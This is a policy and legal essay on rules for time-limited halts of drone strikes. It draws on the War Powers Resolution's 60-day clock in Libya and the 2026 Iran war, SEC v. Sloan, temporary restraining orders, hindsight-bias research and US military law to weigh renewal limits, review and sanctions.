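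In 2011 the Obama administration continued an air campaign in Libya past the 60th day by reading "hostilities" narrowly. According to Just Security, the administration had originally reported the operation as hostilities but now argued that it no longer qualified. It said that American forces had a limited mission in support of NATO, that they faced little danger because there were no ground troops, that the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and that the air strikes were limited in kind. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had taken the opposite view. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the operation, including its drone strikes, constituted hostilities.

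The Libya argument becomes stronger as armies automate, because a force of machines puts few soldiers in danger. In November 2025 an unnamed official in the Trump administration applied it to strikes on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. The official told the Washington Post that most of the strikes came from unmanned aircraft launched too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans. By that reasoning, an automated war might never start the clock.

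A halt rule that banned "attacks" without defining them would have the same weakness.

### The clock in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ran out on 1 May, as CBS News reported. A ceasefire had begun on 7 April. Hegseth told a Senate committee that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". Senators disputed this view in a letter to the Office of Legal Counsel (Senator Kelly's office, *Letter to OLC*, 2026). On 1 May, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated".

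The senators and Just Security both replied that the navy was still blockading Iran. Just Security adds that on 19 April an American destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said on 5 May that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. The Just Security article strongly opposes the war, but these events are hard to reconcile with the letter's statement that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April.

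In July Trump notified Congress of military action that had begun on the 7th. His administration saw that letter as opening a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*. The letter, which Alwakeel News (2026) published in Arabic, also mentions earlier notices of action begun on 9, 26 and 28 June. The Reagan administration similarly reported its clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, which let it reset the clock each time.

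The second window closed in early September, and the war went on. CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* reported in mid-September that the two sides had been exchanging fire for months. The House had just voted 220 to 204 for a withdrawal. Both chambers had passed such a resolution in June, but the White House disputed its validity, and Republican senators reversed course the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026) reported that the Senate rejected another measure later in September. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expected them to remain well short of the votes to override a veto.

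The deadline failed largely because the president, whom it was supposed to bind, also decided whether the clock was running.

### Who gains from silence

Under the War Powers Resolution, military action should stop if Congress doesn't authorise it, so opponents of a war can win by blocking the vote. A president who wants to continue gains nothing from the delay and has to argue that the deadline doesn't apply, by redefining hostilities or announcing that they have ended. A time-limited halt works the other way, because force is allowed again if higher authority does nothing. A division commander who wants the hospital destroyed only has to leave the phone unanswered until the halt lapses at 3:10.

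The opposite default would keep the halt in force until somebody lifted it, as in Sweden, where a safety representative's order to stop dangerous work stands until an authority rules on it. The division commander could then no longer end a halt by simply not responding, but an official who wanted to cripple the brigade could call one and hope that nobody answered. An enemy could exploit either default by jamming communications.

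Requiring a fresh order reduces the problem by separating whether the halt continues from whether the attack goes ahead. If higher authority does not reply, the halt ends, so the person who called it cannot keep the force halted on her own. An attack still requires the brigade commander to order it in his own name. The enemy can gain time by jamming both the division and the brigade, but that is less harmful than letting him cause an attack on a hospital the same way.

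A halt built into a drone is easier to enforce than the War Powers Resolution. Nothing physically stopped American aircraft on the 60th day, whereas a timer in a drone can lock and unlock its weapons without anyone's cooperation. With automatic resumption, however, operations would resume at the exact second the halt lapsed, regardless of what was in the target area.

### Keeping the clock

After the Iran war, it would be unwise to give control of the clock to anyone who gains when the halt lapses. The brigade commander should not have it, and neither should the person who called the halt, who might want to extend it. Each drone should run its own countdown in case its link fails, and a computer outside the brigade should keep an independent log. Any change to the closing time should require a signed message from the confirming authority.

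The captain's window starts when division headquarters acknowledges her request, and that time is not yet known when the drones receive the halt. The halt message should therefore give the latest possible closing time, 3:40, when the drones run short of fuel. After the acknowledgement, a second message changes the closing time to 3:10. A drone that misses the second message holds half an hour longer than the others, which is the safer mistake for a planned strike.

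Drones often get the time from navigation satellites, and an enemy who can fake those signals could push a drone's clock forward an hour and end the halt at once. The countdown should run on a timer inside the drone that is not set by satellite signals. An ordinary quartz timer that drifts by 20 parts in a million is off by less than a tenth of a second after an hour.

The system should also warn people before the window closes. If an officer who is awake and reachable takes 10 minutes on average to respond to a prompt, a five-minute warning will get an answer in time in 39 per cent of cases, and a twenty-minute warning in 86 per cent. So at 2:50 the system could alert the division commander, his deputies, the captain and the brigade commander. The captain could add anything she has learned since her call, and the brigade staff could start checking the list and might see the families arrive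 at three.

### Drones that hear nothing

A drone that has lost its link cannot tell at 3:10 whether the division confirmed the halt, ended it early or never answered. The earlier model gives some idea of how long it is worth waiting to find out. In that model, one halt in ten is warranted, the reviewer is reachable 80 per cent of the time, each needlessly idle minute counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongly resumed attack counts as 900. Suppose the whole force has heard nothing since the halt began and has fuel for another 30 minutes.

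Waiting the full half-hour loses 27 on average, because nine halts in ten are unwarranted. Waiting helps only if the link returns and brings a confirmation. The chance that the division has confirmed a warranted halt is 8 per cent, and obeying that halt would save 900, so regaining the link saves 72 on average. The force should therefore wait if the chance of regaining the link in time is above 27/72, or about 38 per cent.

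If the halt message told the drones which two targets the captain disputed, and the drones kept those off limits on their own, a lapse might do only a third of the harm. A returning link would then be worth 24, and waiting would do more harm than it prevents even if the link were certain to return. Naming the disputed targets in the first message is a precaution that takes little effort, provided the drones store the names and drop them only when an authorised person clears the targets.

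The sum, however, leaves out stale targets and how people would behave if they knew that isolated drones resumed their attacks. A brigade commander who didn't want to sign a fresh order could switch off the radio relay and let the drones attack without one. A drone without a link should therefore never have more freedom than one with a link. If the rule requires a fresh order, the drone holds fire until it must return to base. If the rule is stepwise, the drone may attack only the fixed sites that it can check with its own sensors.

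Some drones may receive a confirmation that others miss, so part of the force could attack while the rest holds. Any drone that receives a signed message about the halt should pass it to its neighbours, which can check the signature themselves. To block the message, an enemy would have to jam the short links between drones as well as the long link to headquarters.

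## Repeated halts on the same facts

If the captain's halt lapses at 3:10, another official could call a new one at 3:11 for the same reason. Serial halts are successive halts on the same facts that together outlast one window. A time limit is worth little if officials can call them freely. With a 36-minute window, 200 authorised callers could stop the force for 120 hours without any confirmation. Even if senior officers respond as in the earlier model, where a mistaken halt lasts 15 minutes on average, 200 calls would idle the force for 50 hours. If each official may call one halt a day, 40 officials whose halts run the full 36 minutes can keep the force idle permanently.

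Drones that can circle for only 90 minutes would have to return to base during the third 36-minute halt in a row. Officials alarmed by the same bad map layer might call halts one after another in good faith, without colluding, and a single determined caller could renew her own halt all night.

The captain may need a second halt, which a flat ban would prevent. Even if the hospital and the waterworks stay off limits after the first halt lapses, the software that listed them may have listed other protected sites, and nobody at division headquarters has checked.

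### Thirty-seven orders of ten days each

The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in share trading in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978). Congress had authorised the Commission, which regulates the stock markets, to suspend trading in a security for "a period not exceeding ten days" if it thought the public interest and the protection of investors required it. The Commission did not have to warn anyone or hold a hearing first.

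On 29 November 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, apparently over misleading press releases, and it kept issuing ten-day orders until 26 January 1975. Trading then resumed for three months. After Canadian police began investigating alleged manipulation of the share price, the Commission suspended trading again on 29 April 1975, issuing 37 consecutive orders that lasted until 2 May 1976.

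Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares and argued his own case, challenged the orders. In October 1975 an appeals court dismissed most of his claims as frivolous and told him to raise the repeated orders again after a hearing the Commission had offered him, but the hearing never took place. He sued again on 23 April 1976, and the suspensions stopped nine days later. The Commission then argued that there was too little evidence that he would face such a chain again. The Court replied that orders this short always end before a court can rule on them, and that the company's history made another chain likely. No outside reviewer will rule on a 36-minute halt while it lasts either, so any limit on repeats has to take effect when the second halt is called.

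The Commission argued that it could renew a suspension without a new fraud. If it could suspend a stock for a new fraud 30 days after an earlier suspension, it reasoned, it could also do so after ten days, and the law did not mention new frauds. The Court answered that a power to act on a new fraud does not imply a power to act again on the old one. The Commission also objected that injunctions take time and evidence and bind only wrongdoers. In the Court's view, however, Congress had decided that ten days was enough to gather evidence, and the Commission had sought an injunction against Canadian Javelin just as the first chain of suspensions began. Finally, the Commission argued that its practice dated from 1944 and that a Senate committee had accepted it in the 1960s. The Court found no sign that the Commission had ever examined its legal authority in detail, and it refused to let a few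 remarks in committee papers override a plain limit in the law.

The Court therefore held that ten days was the maximum for "any single set of circumstances", however often the Commission checked that a suspension was still necessary. The suspension power let the Commission act at once while it prepared slower remedies, such as an injunction. All nine justices agreed with the result.

At the hearing, the Commission's lawyer offered three separate grounds for the second chain of orders: the alleged manipulation, a change of management and the company's failure to file current reports. The Court doubted that they were separate, because the change of management looked suspicious only in light of the alleged manipulation. Even if all three grounds had been valid and separate, 34 of the orders would still have had no new ground to support them.

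The Court did not decide whether the Commission could issue back-to-back suspensions for two different emergencies. Justice Brennan, who agreed only with the result, wrote that he would strongly disfavour this unless the Commission gave its reasons each time. Its public notices had used the same stock sentence for almost every order, and one company's suspension had lasted 13 years. He feared that the ruling would have no force without stated reasons, presumably because nobody could tell whether the facts were new. Justice Blackmun would have allowed some renewals on the same facts in an emergency, for instance if the Commission could not inform the public about a suspected fraud within ten days.

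Like these suspensions, a halt is a short-term power to act while somebody prepares a proper decision. But the Commission was renewing its own orders, and it could have gone to court at any time. The captain has no court to go to, and if division headquarters ignores her request, a strict rule against renewal leaves her no way to extend the halt.

### Orders that outlive their limit

Judges face a similar limit when they order somebody to stop before hearing that person's side. Under Rule 65(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a restraining order issued without notice expires after at most 14 days. Before then, the judge may extend it for the same length of time for good cause, with reasons on the record, or the other side may agree to a longer extension. The judge must hold a hearing on a longer injunction as early as possible. If the party that obtained the order does not argue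 for the injunction there, the judge must dissolve the order.

A judge can refuse an extension if the plaintiffs have not shown good cause, as happened in *Sample Farms, LLC, et al. v. ConocoPhillips Company* (2015), where the plaintiffs asked for one late on the day before their order expired. The rule is still more lenient than *Sloan* because it does not require new facts. This difference makes sense because a judge with no stake in the dispute grants the extension, whereas the Commission extended its own orders.

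When an order runs past its limit, courts ask whether a proper hearing took place. In *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974), a California court had issued an order on 18 May 1970 against a strike. The case moved to a federal court two days later, and under the ten-day limit of the time the order expired on 30 May. The union struck again in November, and the federal court held it in contempt. The US Supreme Court ruled that the union had not violated an order because none was in effect. The union's earlier failed attempt to have the order dissolved did not extend it. The Court reasoned that the employers had the burden of seeking an injunction, and that people under an order should not have to guess how long it lasts.

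A federal court froze the assets of a Florida lawyer's client, held a two-day hearing with seven witnesses, and told both sides that the freeze would continue until it ruled. Once the lawyer thought the time limit had passed, he asked the court whether it had issued an injunction. He eventually heard that it had not, and in 1994 he moved about $92,000 from the client's trust account to his own firm. In *Levine v. Comcoa Ltd*, Judge Edmondson (1995) upheld the finding of contempt. He reasoned that an order that continues past its time limit after notice and a full hearing becomes an injunction, which the lawyer should have obeyed and appealed. Without notice and a hearing, the order "falls of its own weight".

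Judge Hill agreed with the result reluctantly. He wrote that a time limit protects nobody if an order can become an injunction by outlasting it.

Courts have treated temporary restraining orders that run past their time limit as injunctions so that they can be appealed. *Appealable TROs* (Genetin, 2023) explains that a temporary restraining order normally cannot be appealed, while an injunction can. In *Pan Am. World Airways, Inc. v. Flight Engineers' Intern. Ass'n* (1962), the Second Circuit therefore allowed an appeal against an order that had run past its limit, because it had the same practical effect as an injunction. An army should not copy this, because a drone operator needs to know immediately whether a halt is still in force and cannot wait for a court to classify it. An unconfirmed halt should end at its closing time, regardless of what anyone intended.

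### The same reasons, a new deployment

On 4 October 2025 a federal judge used Rule 65(b) to temporarily bar the Trump administration from sending Oregon's National Guard to Portland. The administration then turned to troops from California and Texas, which looked like an attempt to get round her order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Blocked by Judge From Sending California Troops to Oregon* (2025). The Oregon Department of Justice asked her for a new order or a wider version of the old one in its *Motion for a Second Temporary Restraining Order* (2025).

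Judge Immergut issued a new order the next day, covering National Guard troops from any state. Lawfare's notes of the hearing, *Emergency Hearing on Sending California and Texas National Guard to Oregon*, record that she relied on the reasons she had already given. She later extended both orders by 14 days, according to Cyprus Mail's *US judge extends block on Trump deploying National Guard in Portland Oregon* (2025). On 2 November, after a three-day trial, her *Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (Immergut, 2025) barred the deployments until 7 November, when she planned to give her final decision.

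The protests in Portland had not changed between the judge's first two orders, but the government had taken a new action. A rule against repeated halts on the same facts needs an exception for such actions. If the brigade commander puts the hospital back on the list under a different target number, the captain should be able to halt the force again immediately. The November injunction also covered any later order that sent another state's troops to Oregon "based on the same predicate conditions". An army could likewise forbid a commander to order a blocked attack again on the evidence that failed the first time.

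The comparison is weak on timing because Judge Immergut had four weeks between her first order and the injunction, and the troops waiting to deploy faced no fuel limit.

### Four rules against renewal

Two cases can help test possible rules. In one, the captain is right about her list, but division headquarters never answers, so her halt lapses. In the other, twenty officials who oppose the campaign take turns calling halts on the same pretext. Each halt lasts 36 minutes, so together they idle the force for 12 hours.

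The rule closest to *Sloan* allows one halt per set of facts, whoever calls it. This ends the twenty officials' scheme after 36 minutes, unless they think of a different pretext for each call. But it also prevents the captain from calling a second halt on the same facts, and it can be abused. An officer who wants the hospital destroyed could halt the force over it himself at midnight, when he knows that nobody will answer. The halt would lapse, and the captain could not use the same facts to call another two hours later.

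Another possibility is to allow **a second halt only on new evidence**. The captain can halt again if a drone photographs ambulances outside a listed building, but not if she has only the same map and the same unanswered question. New evidence may be easier to find than it sounds, because a list of 40 targets probably contains several harmless oddities. A group of officials that found ten and revealed them one at a time could stop the force for six hours.

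**Automatic referral upward** sends a second request for confirmation to a higher headquarters. In the earlier model, adding a second 36-minute halt and asking the same officer who did not answer the first time cuts the share of warranted halts that lapse only from 22 to 20 per cent, and raises the expected loss from 33 to 38. If the second request goes to a different officer who is just as easy to reach, the share falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to 21.

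Referring the matter to higher headquarters does little on its own to stop the twenty officials, who can keep calling after headquarters has turned them down. It also doesn't help the captain if the higher commander wants the attack too, or if the enemy has jammed both headquarters' communications.

The last candidate is **a waiting period** of, say, two hours after each halt. A computer can enforce it without judging anybody's evidence. It limits the twenty officials to halting the drones for 36 minutes in every 156, or 23 per cent of the time. But the drones could hit the rest of a bad list within minutes of a halt lapsing, long before the captain could call another. The waiting period would also prevent an infantry officer from stopping drones he saw turning towards his own men, even though his reason had nothing to do with the hospital.

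| Rule | Real fault that nobody reviewed | Twenty officials taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| One halt per set of facts | Fails | Works until they invent a new pretext |
| New evidence for a second halt | Fails unless new evidence turns up | Works until they reveal oddities one by one |
| Referral upward | Works if the higher officer is reachable and honest | Fails if they can keep calling after a refusal |
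| Two-hour waiting period | Fails | Still idles the force 23 per cent of the time |

The combined rule works better if it treats silence and refusal differently. A lack of reply gives no information about the hospital, so the captain should still be able to rely on the same facts for another halt. Under a similar rule published by North Dakota Courts, a restraining order lasts 28 days, but if the party that obtained it cannot get a hearing in time, the judge may extend it until the earliest possible one. An army would need a firmer limit, since an enemy can jam a radio link indefinitely. One further window, with the request going to a higher headquarters, seems enough.

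A refusal with a stated reason is a decision, so it should bind every caller unless new evidence appears. Under this rule, the twenty officials could get at most two windows, or 72 minutes, from one pretext. The captain's second request would go to the corps, the headquarters above the division. Her drones must turn for home at 3:40, so the second halt could last only 30 minutes. But on the earlier figures, an officer at corps would answer within that time in 76 per cent of cases.

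The rule would still need a separate limit for groups with many pretexts. It could cap unconfirmed halts of the whole force at three hours a day. After that, officials could still block strikes on individual targets but would need confirmation to halt the whole force again. They could therefore still protect a hospital after a hostile group had used up the allowance.

### Who decides whether the facts are new

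When a halt lapses unless a higher officer confirms it, the question of whether a second halt rests on the same facts arises only after a refusal. There may then be very little time to answer it. The person calling the second halt will usually claim that the evidence is new, and the officer who refused the first has a reason to deny it. Software can check whether two halts name the same target, but it may mistake an old photograph for a new one.

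A workable compromise is to let the second halt take effect immediately for ten minutes. During that time, a duty officer at the next headquarters who had no part in the refusal decides whether the caller has sent anything important that the first reviewer lacked. If so, the halt gets a full window and a proper review. If not, or if the officer doesn't answer, it ends. This decision is much easier than finding out whether the enemy is using a hospital. Twenty officials could still use up 200 minutes by each making one false claim, so these short halts should count towards the daily cap.

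The duty officer also needs a way to tell whether a ground is really new. The Court's treatment of Canadian Javelin's change of management suggests asking whether the new ground would justify a halt even if the earlier one were false. If a second official argues that the whole list is unreliable because it contains a hospital, his argument fails if the building turns out to be a barracks, so his ground is not new. If he reports a friendly patrol beside target 17, his ground is new because the patrol is in danger whatever the building is.

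Evidence should count as new if the reviewer had not seen it, even if it is old. For example, the captain might find a week-old photograph at 3:20 that nobody had opened. This rule lets a group hold evidence back and release it slowly, but nobody can prove that in ten minutes, so the review afterwards should deal with it. The duty officer can check whether evidence is new only if the caller and the reviewer both gave reasons. A refusal without a reason should therefore count as silence, which would let the captain take the same facts to the corps.

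## Review afterwards and sanctions for abuse

Suppose that the day after the captain's halt, new pictures show that the building on the list is a working hospital. Or suppose they show that it is a barracks with an old red cross on its roof, and that an enemy rocket battery escaped while the drones were circling and has since killed four soldiers. The captain made the same decision on the same evidence in both cases, so a fair review should judge her conduct the same way.

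### From the halt to the findings

As soon as the captain calls the halt, the system should automatically save the records the review will need: the target list and its earlier versions, the map layers, the drones' pictures, whatever was on the captain's screens, and every message with its time of receipt. A copy should go outside the brigade immediately, because otherwise the commander who approved the target list could correct it unnoticed before the review.

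Within a day, the captain writes down what she saw, what she had time to check and how likely she thought it was that the two sites were protected. She should do this before anybody tells her what the building was. The brigade commander and the officers who received her request write their own accounts. Meanwhile a technician looks for the fault in the targeting software, because the staff will use it again that evening.

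Three officers from another division then review the halt. None of them should have approved the list, ruled on the halt or written performance reports on anyone who did. One should be a legal adviser who works night shifts and knows what a captain can realistically check in ten minutes.

The reviewers first decide whether the captain was honest and careful, using a file that stops at 2:10, when she called the halt. They sign that finding within, say, 30 days, and only afterwards see the later evidence and decide whether the halt was warranted. If she learned something during the halt and kept it to herself, they examine that separately. The saved records also show when each official first opened a photograph, which helps expose a group that held evidence back to justify a second halt.

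A halt can be warranted but abusive, or unwarranted but not abusive. The first would happen if an officer invented a report of a clinic at target 17 to protect a warehouse he partly owns, and there turned out to be a real clinic next door.

### Why the reviewers should not know how it ended

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one in three chance. Those who had read that the British won put it at more than half. Other groups were told that a different outcome had happened, and they too rated the one they were given as more likely. In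 a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the result, but it still influenced them.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect on judgements of blame in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). About three-quarters of the people who judged a city's flood risk in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify an extra precaution. Most of those who knew that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions designed to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

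The volunteers were not officers reviewing a colleague, but the results suggest that telling reviewers to disregard the outcome is not enough. It is better to keep the outcome from them, so they should come from another division where the story has not spread. Even then, they might guess that an investigation means something went wrong, so they should review every halt, mixed with a random sample of nights when nobody called one. The sample would also reveal some faults that everybody missed.

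### Error, carelessness and abuse

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The captain used the current map, and the map was wrong | No sanction, and the army corrects the map |
| Carelessness | She used last month's map, although the current one was open on the next screen | Retraining, then loss of halt authority if it happens again |
| Abuse | She knew the building was empty and wanted to delay the campaign | Loss of halt authority and prosecution |

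Whether an error was careless depends on what a reasonable officer could have checked in the time available. An officer may reasonably call a halt before looking for a newer map if the drones are two minutes away, but she has time to look if they are an hour away.

A finding of abuse requires proof of what the caller knew or intended. An officer who has criticised the war may still have honestly believed that a target was a hospital. If the reviewers suspect abuse, they may need to suspend her authority to call halts while they investigate, but the brigade commander shouldn't be able to do so. Otherwise he could accuse her in the morning and repeat the attack that night without interference.

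### Offences in the US military code

The main offences are in the U.S. Code's *Punitive Articles* (2024), part of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The Department of Defense's *Manual for Courts-Martial* (2023) explains what prosecutors must prove and gives the maximum punishments. The department's *Current Publications* page lists a 2024 manual and amendments proposed in 2025, so some details may have changed.

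| Offence | State of mind or fault required | Maximum punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 92, breaking a general order or regulation | No proof that the accused knew of it | 2 years' confinement |
| Article 92, disobeying another lawful order | Actual knowledge of the order | 6 months |
| Article 92, dereliction of duty | Neglect, culpable inefficiency or wilfulness | 3 months to 2 years |
| Article 94, mutiny | Intent to usurp or override lawful military authority | Death |
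| Article 99, causing a false alarm before the enemy | No particular intent, but no reasonable or sufficient justification or excuse | Death |
| Article 99, endangering a unit before the enemy | Disobedience, neglect or intentional misconduct | Death |
| Article 99, failing to do one's utmost against the enemy | Wilfulness | Death |

If the captain had no halt power and stopped the drones against orders, she would be in serious trouble under Article 92. A regulation authorising halts would largely answer that charge. A division commander could not ban halts that a department-wide regulation allowed, because under the manual a general order is unlawful if it conflicts with lawful orders from higher up.

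The regulation wouldn't protect a careless officer. If it required callers to check the current map when they had time, skipping the check could be dereliction through neglect. The maximum confinement is three months, or 18 months if the neglect caused someone's death or serious injury. Under the manual, ineptitude alone isn't dereliction. Its example is a recruit who tries hard throughout rifle training and still fails to qualify. An officer who checks the map as well as she can and misreads it is in much the same position.

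The offense of mutiny does not fit a single lawful halt well. Mutiny by refusing orders or duty requires at least two people acting together. One person can commit mutiny by creating violence or a disturbance, but only if they intend to override lawful military authority. The captain would be using a power the army gave her and asking a higher officer to decide.

The twenty officials who took turns calling halts on a pretext are easier to suspect of mutiny. A court can infer intent from what people do, and the manual's definition includes a persistent, concerted refusal to do one's duty. But a prosecutor would still have to show that calling halts amounted to such a refusal, which is doubtful if the rules formally allowed each halt.

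Article 94 also makes it an offence to witness a mutiny and not do one's utmost to suppress it. Under the manual, doing one's utmost can include using deadly force if reasonably necessary. An officer who mistook a lawful halt for a mutiny might therefore think he had to stop the captain at gunpoint, so everyone at headquarters needs to know who has the power to order a halt and what that power allows.

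Article 99 could apply even though the captain works far from the fighting. The manual defines being "before or in the presence of the enemy" by a person's tactical role, not by distance, and its examples include an anti-aircraft crew miles from enemy lines. An officer helping to run a drone attack probably meets that definition. Article 99 would not apply to a civilian defence official who called a halt, because it covers only members of the armed forces.

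The false-alarm offence covers false or disturbing reports as well as false use of an alarm signal, and it does not require intent to deceive. In the manual's sample charge, the accused sounds the alarm "needlessly and without authority". A halt power would provide the authority, and a list that appears to contain a hospital should count as reasonable justification even if the building turns out to be a barracks. Someone who called a halt carelessly would have a weaker defence.

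The sample charge for failing to do one's utmost is even closer to a halt, since it describes someone who orders troops to stop advancing while the enemy is retreating. The offence requires a duty to engage the enemy and a wilful failure to do so. The halt regulation should therefore state that a halt suspends the duty to attack for the units it covers. It should also require anyone calling a halt to exempt defensive fire, because a careless halt that left a unit exposed could count as endangering it through neglect. A mere error of judgement does not count as intentional misconduct under the endangerment offence.

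Threatening a careless caller with a death sentence, however unlikely, would be strange while encouraging people to speak up. The Pentagon could direct prosecutors to charge careless calls as dereliction, but only Congress could remove them from Article 99, which covers misbehaviour before the enemy. A caller who deliberately lied could be charged under Article 107, which covers false official statements, in addition to any Article 99 charge.

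### How penalties change the decision to halt

Suppose the captain thinks a halt is warranted with probability p. As in the earlier model, a mistaken halt causes harm c for each minute of a window of T minutes, and a warranted halt prevents harm H. Calling it does more good than harm on average if pH is greater than (1−p)cT, which is the same as:

p > cT/(cT+H)

With c = 1, T = 36 and H = 900, the threshold is 36/936, or about 4 per cent. For a strike near a hospital, with H = 9,000 and a one-hour window, it is 0.7 per cent.

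The captain may also think about her career. Let A be the damage she expects to it from calling a mistaken halt, and M the damage she expects from staying silent when a halt was warranted. If she considers only herself, she halts when p is greater than A/(A+M). If A and M are equal, she waits until she is 50 per cent sure that a halt is warranted. At 20 per cent she stays silent, although a halt would prevent 180 units of expected harm and cause only 29.

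The two thresholds match when A/M = cT/H. In the main example that ratio is 36/900, so the caller's penalty for a mistaken halt should be one twenty-fifth of the penalty for a missed one.

The formula leaves out warranted halts that lapse before anyone confirms them, which made up 22 per cent of warranted halts in the earlier model. Including them raises the threshold to 4.9 per cent. The formula also assumes that every mistaken halt lasts the full 36 minutes, but reviewers end many early and the average is 15 minutes. Correcting both assumptions lowers the threshold to 2.1 per cent, and the ratio becomes about 1 to 47.

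An army could in theory reach these ratios by punishing silence severely, but everybody notices a halt, while a missed fault may never come to light. If reviewers discovered only one missed fault in five, the penalty for each one they found would have to be 125 times the penalty for a mistaken halt. Officers under that threat would probably call halts over trivial oddities, or avoid looking at the target list so that nobody could accuse them of missing anything.

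An officer who calls a halt by honest mistake should face almost no consequences. She will still have to explain herself to an annoyed colonel, and that may be enough to discourage frivolous halts. Officers should still have a duty to report serious doubts, and those who saw the problem and deliberately kept quiet should be punished.

The risk of wrongful punishment also counts towards A. If courts sent one in a hundred honest but mistaken callers to prison for five years, a mistaken halt would mean an average of 18 days in prison. To match the main example's ratio of 1 to 25, a missed halt would have to mean an average of about 15 months in prison. An army that wants harsh sentences for abuse therefore needs to be very good at telling abuse from error.

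Punishing carelessness does less to discourage officers who call halts in good faith, as long as they can predict what reviewers will consider careless. A short checklist would help. If the rule requires only that an officer check the current map when there is time, an officer who has checked it knows she won't be punished for carelessness.

### Paying for a mistaken restraint

American civil courts make parties pay for some mistaken restraints without proof of bad faith. Rule 65(c) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* requires a party seeking a restraining order or preliminary injunction to give security, such as a deposit or bond, to cover the costs and damages of anyone wrongfully restrained. *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* (Crouch, 2026) describes such bonds as a way to price the risk that early relief turns out to be wrong.

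The sums can be large. An injunction, later dissolved, stopped the telephone company Verizon from cutting off a customer over unpaid fees. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the release of $16 million in security to Verizon.

*U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc.* (Droney, 2014) is a useful case for thinking about halts. D.I.D. resold telephone services it bought from Windstream. Windstream believed this broke their contract and threatened to cut D.I.D. off. On 21 May 2012 a judge ordered Windstream to continue the service temporarily and required D.I.D. to deposit $314,672.80, twice its latest monthly bill. The judge ended the order a month later, and D.I.D. dropped its case the next day.

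The judge nevertheless awarded Windstream $227,271.92 from the deposit. He thought Windstream needed a final decision on the merits of the dispute, and he treated D.I.D.'s withdrawal as one. The appeals court agreed that D.I.D. could not escape a claim by dropping the case, but it rejected the rest of his reasoning. It held that once D.I.D. had withdrawn, Windstream needed only a finding that the order had wrongfully restrained it. The court sent the case back because the judge had not decided whether, and for how long, the restraint was wrongful. The contract appeared to require thirty days' notice, so the order might have been justified until 3 June and wrongful after that. D.I.D. had the burden of showing that the restraint was justified.

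A review of a halt could borrow two of these ideas. A caller who withdraws her halt should still face a review. Otherwise an abuser could stop an attack at the critical moment and then cancel the halt to avoid questions. The reviewers should also ask whether the halt was justified for only part of its duration. If the captain called the halt at 2:10, learned at 2:30 that the building was a barracks, and told nobody until 3:10, she is at fault for the last forty minutes but not for the first twenty, when she was honestly mistaken.

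A deposit would not suit military halts well. D.I.D. kept its telephone service because of the order, so it was fair that D.I.D. bore the risk of being wrong. The captain gains nothing personally if a hospital survives, and the army wants her to report such dangers, so the army should bear the loss when she makes an honest mistake. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 214 Injunctions* notes that courts cannot require security from the United States or its officers, so an official acting for the government would not have to pay a deposit even in court.

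Courts do not always enforce the rule against other parties either. In a letter to the Attorney General, Senator Grassley complained that judges routinely ignore it, and argued that it matters most for orders against the government, which can cost taxpayers billions. If he is right about the amounts, few people could afford full security for such an order. A captain couldn't pay for an idle brigade, and money would not make up for soldiers killed by a rocket battery that escaped during the halt.

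### A limited number of halts

An army could instead give each caller an annual allowance of three mistaken halts. Warranted halts would not count, and a third mistake would end the caller's power to call halts for the rest of the year. If honest officials each call about one mistaken halt every three years, as assumed earlier, only about one in 160 would use up the allowance in a given year. With twenty callers and a 36-minute window, mistaken halts could idle the force for at most 36 hours a year.

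An officer who will lose the power to call halts after one more mistake has a reason to save it for stronger cases. Suppose the captain sees a target with a 10 per cent chance of being protected. On the main example's figures, a halt brings an expected net benefit of 58, so it is worth calling. But suppose she also expects a case later in the year where the chance is 50 per cent and the net benefit is 432. If she halts now, there is a 90 per cent chance that she loses the power before that case arises, an expected loss of 389. That loss is larger than the benefit of halting now, so she stays silent even if she cares only about preventing harm.

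A better version would still let her halt an attack on an individual target by herself after the third mistake, but require a second official's agreement to halt the whole force. Retraining would restore her full authority. The count would then show which callers need help without tempting them to save their last halt for something more important. Twenty officials acting together could still make sixty mistaken halts before the limit affected them all, so the daily cap on unconfirmed halts would still be necessary.

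### Superiors who ignore or obstruct a halt

American military law punishes disobeying a superior far more severely than disobeying a subordinate. A captain who wilfully disobeys a lawful command from the colonel who leads her brigade can be sentenced to death in time of war under Article 90. That article does not apply to a colonel who ignores the captain's halt, because she is not his superior. He could still be guilty under Article 92 if he had a duty to obey her, as an officer may have to obey a sentry, but the maximum punishment is a bad-conduct discharge, loss of pay and six months' confinement.

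The army could raise the maximum to two years by putting the halt rule in a general regulation. The Department of Defense manual warns that prosecutors may be unable to enforce a regulation that offers only guidance, so "No commander may resume attacks during a halt" would work better than "commanders should give due weight to a halt". Prosecutors would not have to prove that the colonel had read the regulation, and they could use the system's log to establish whether the halt itself had reached him.

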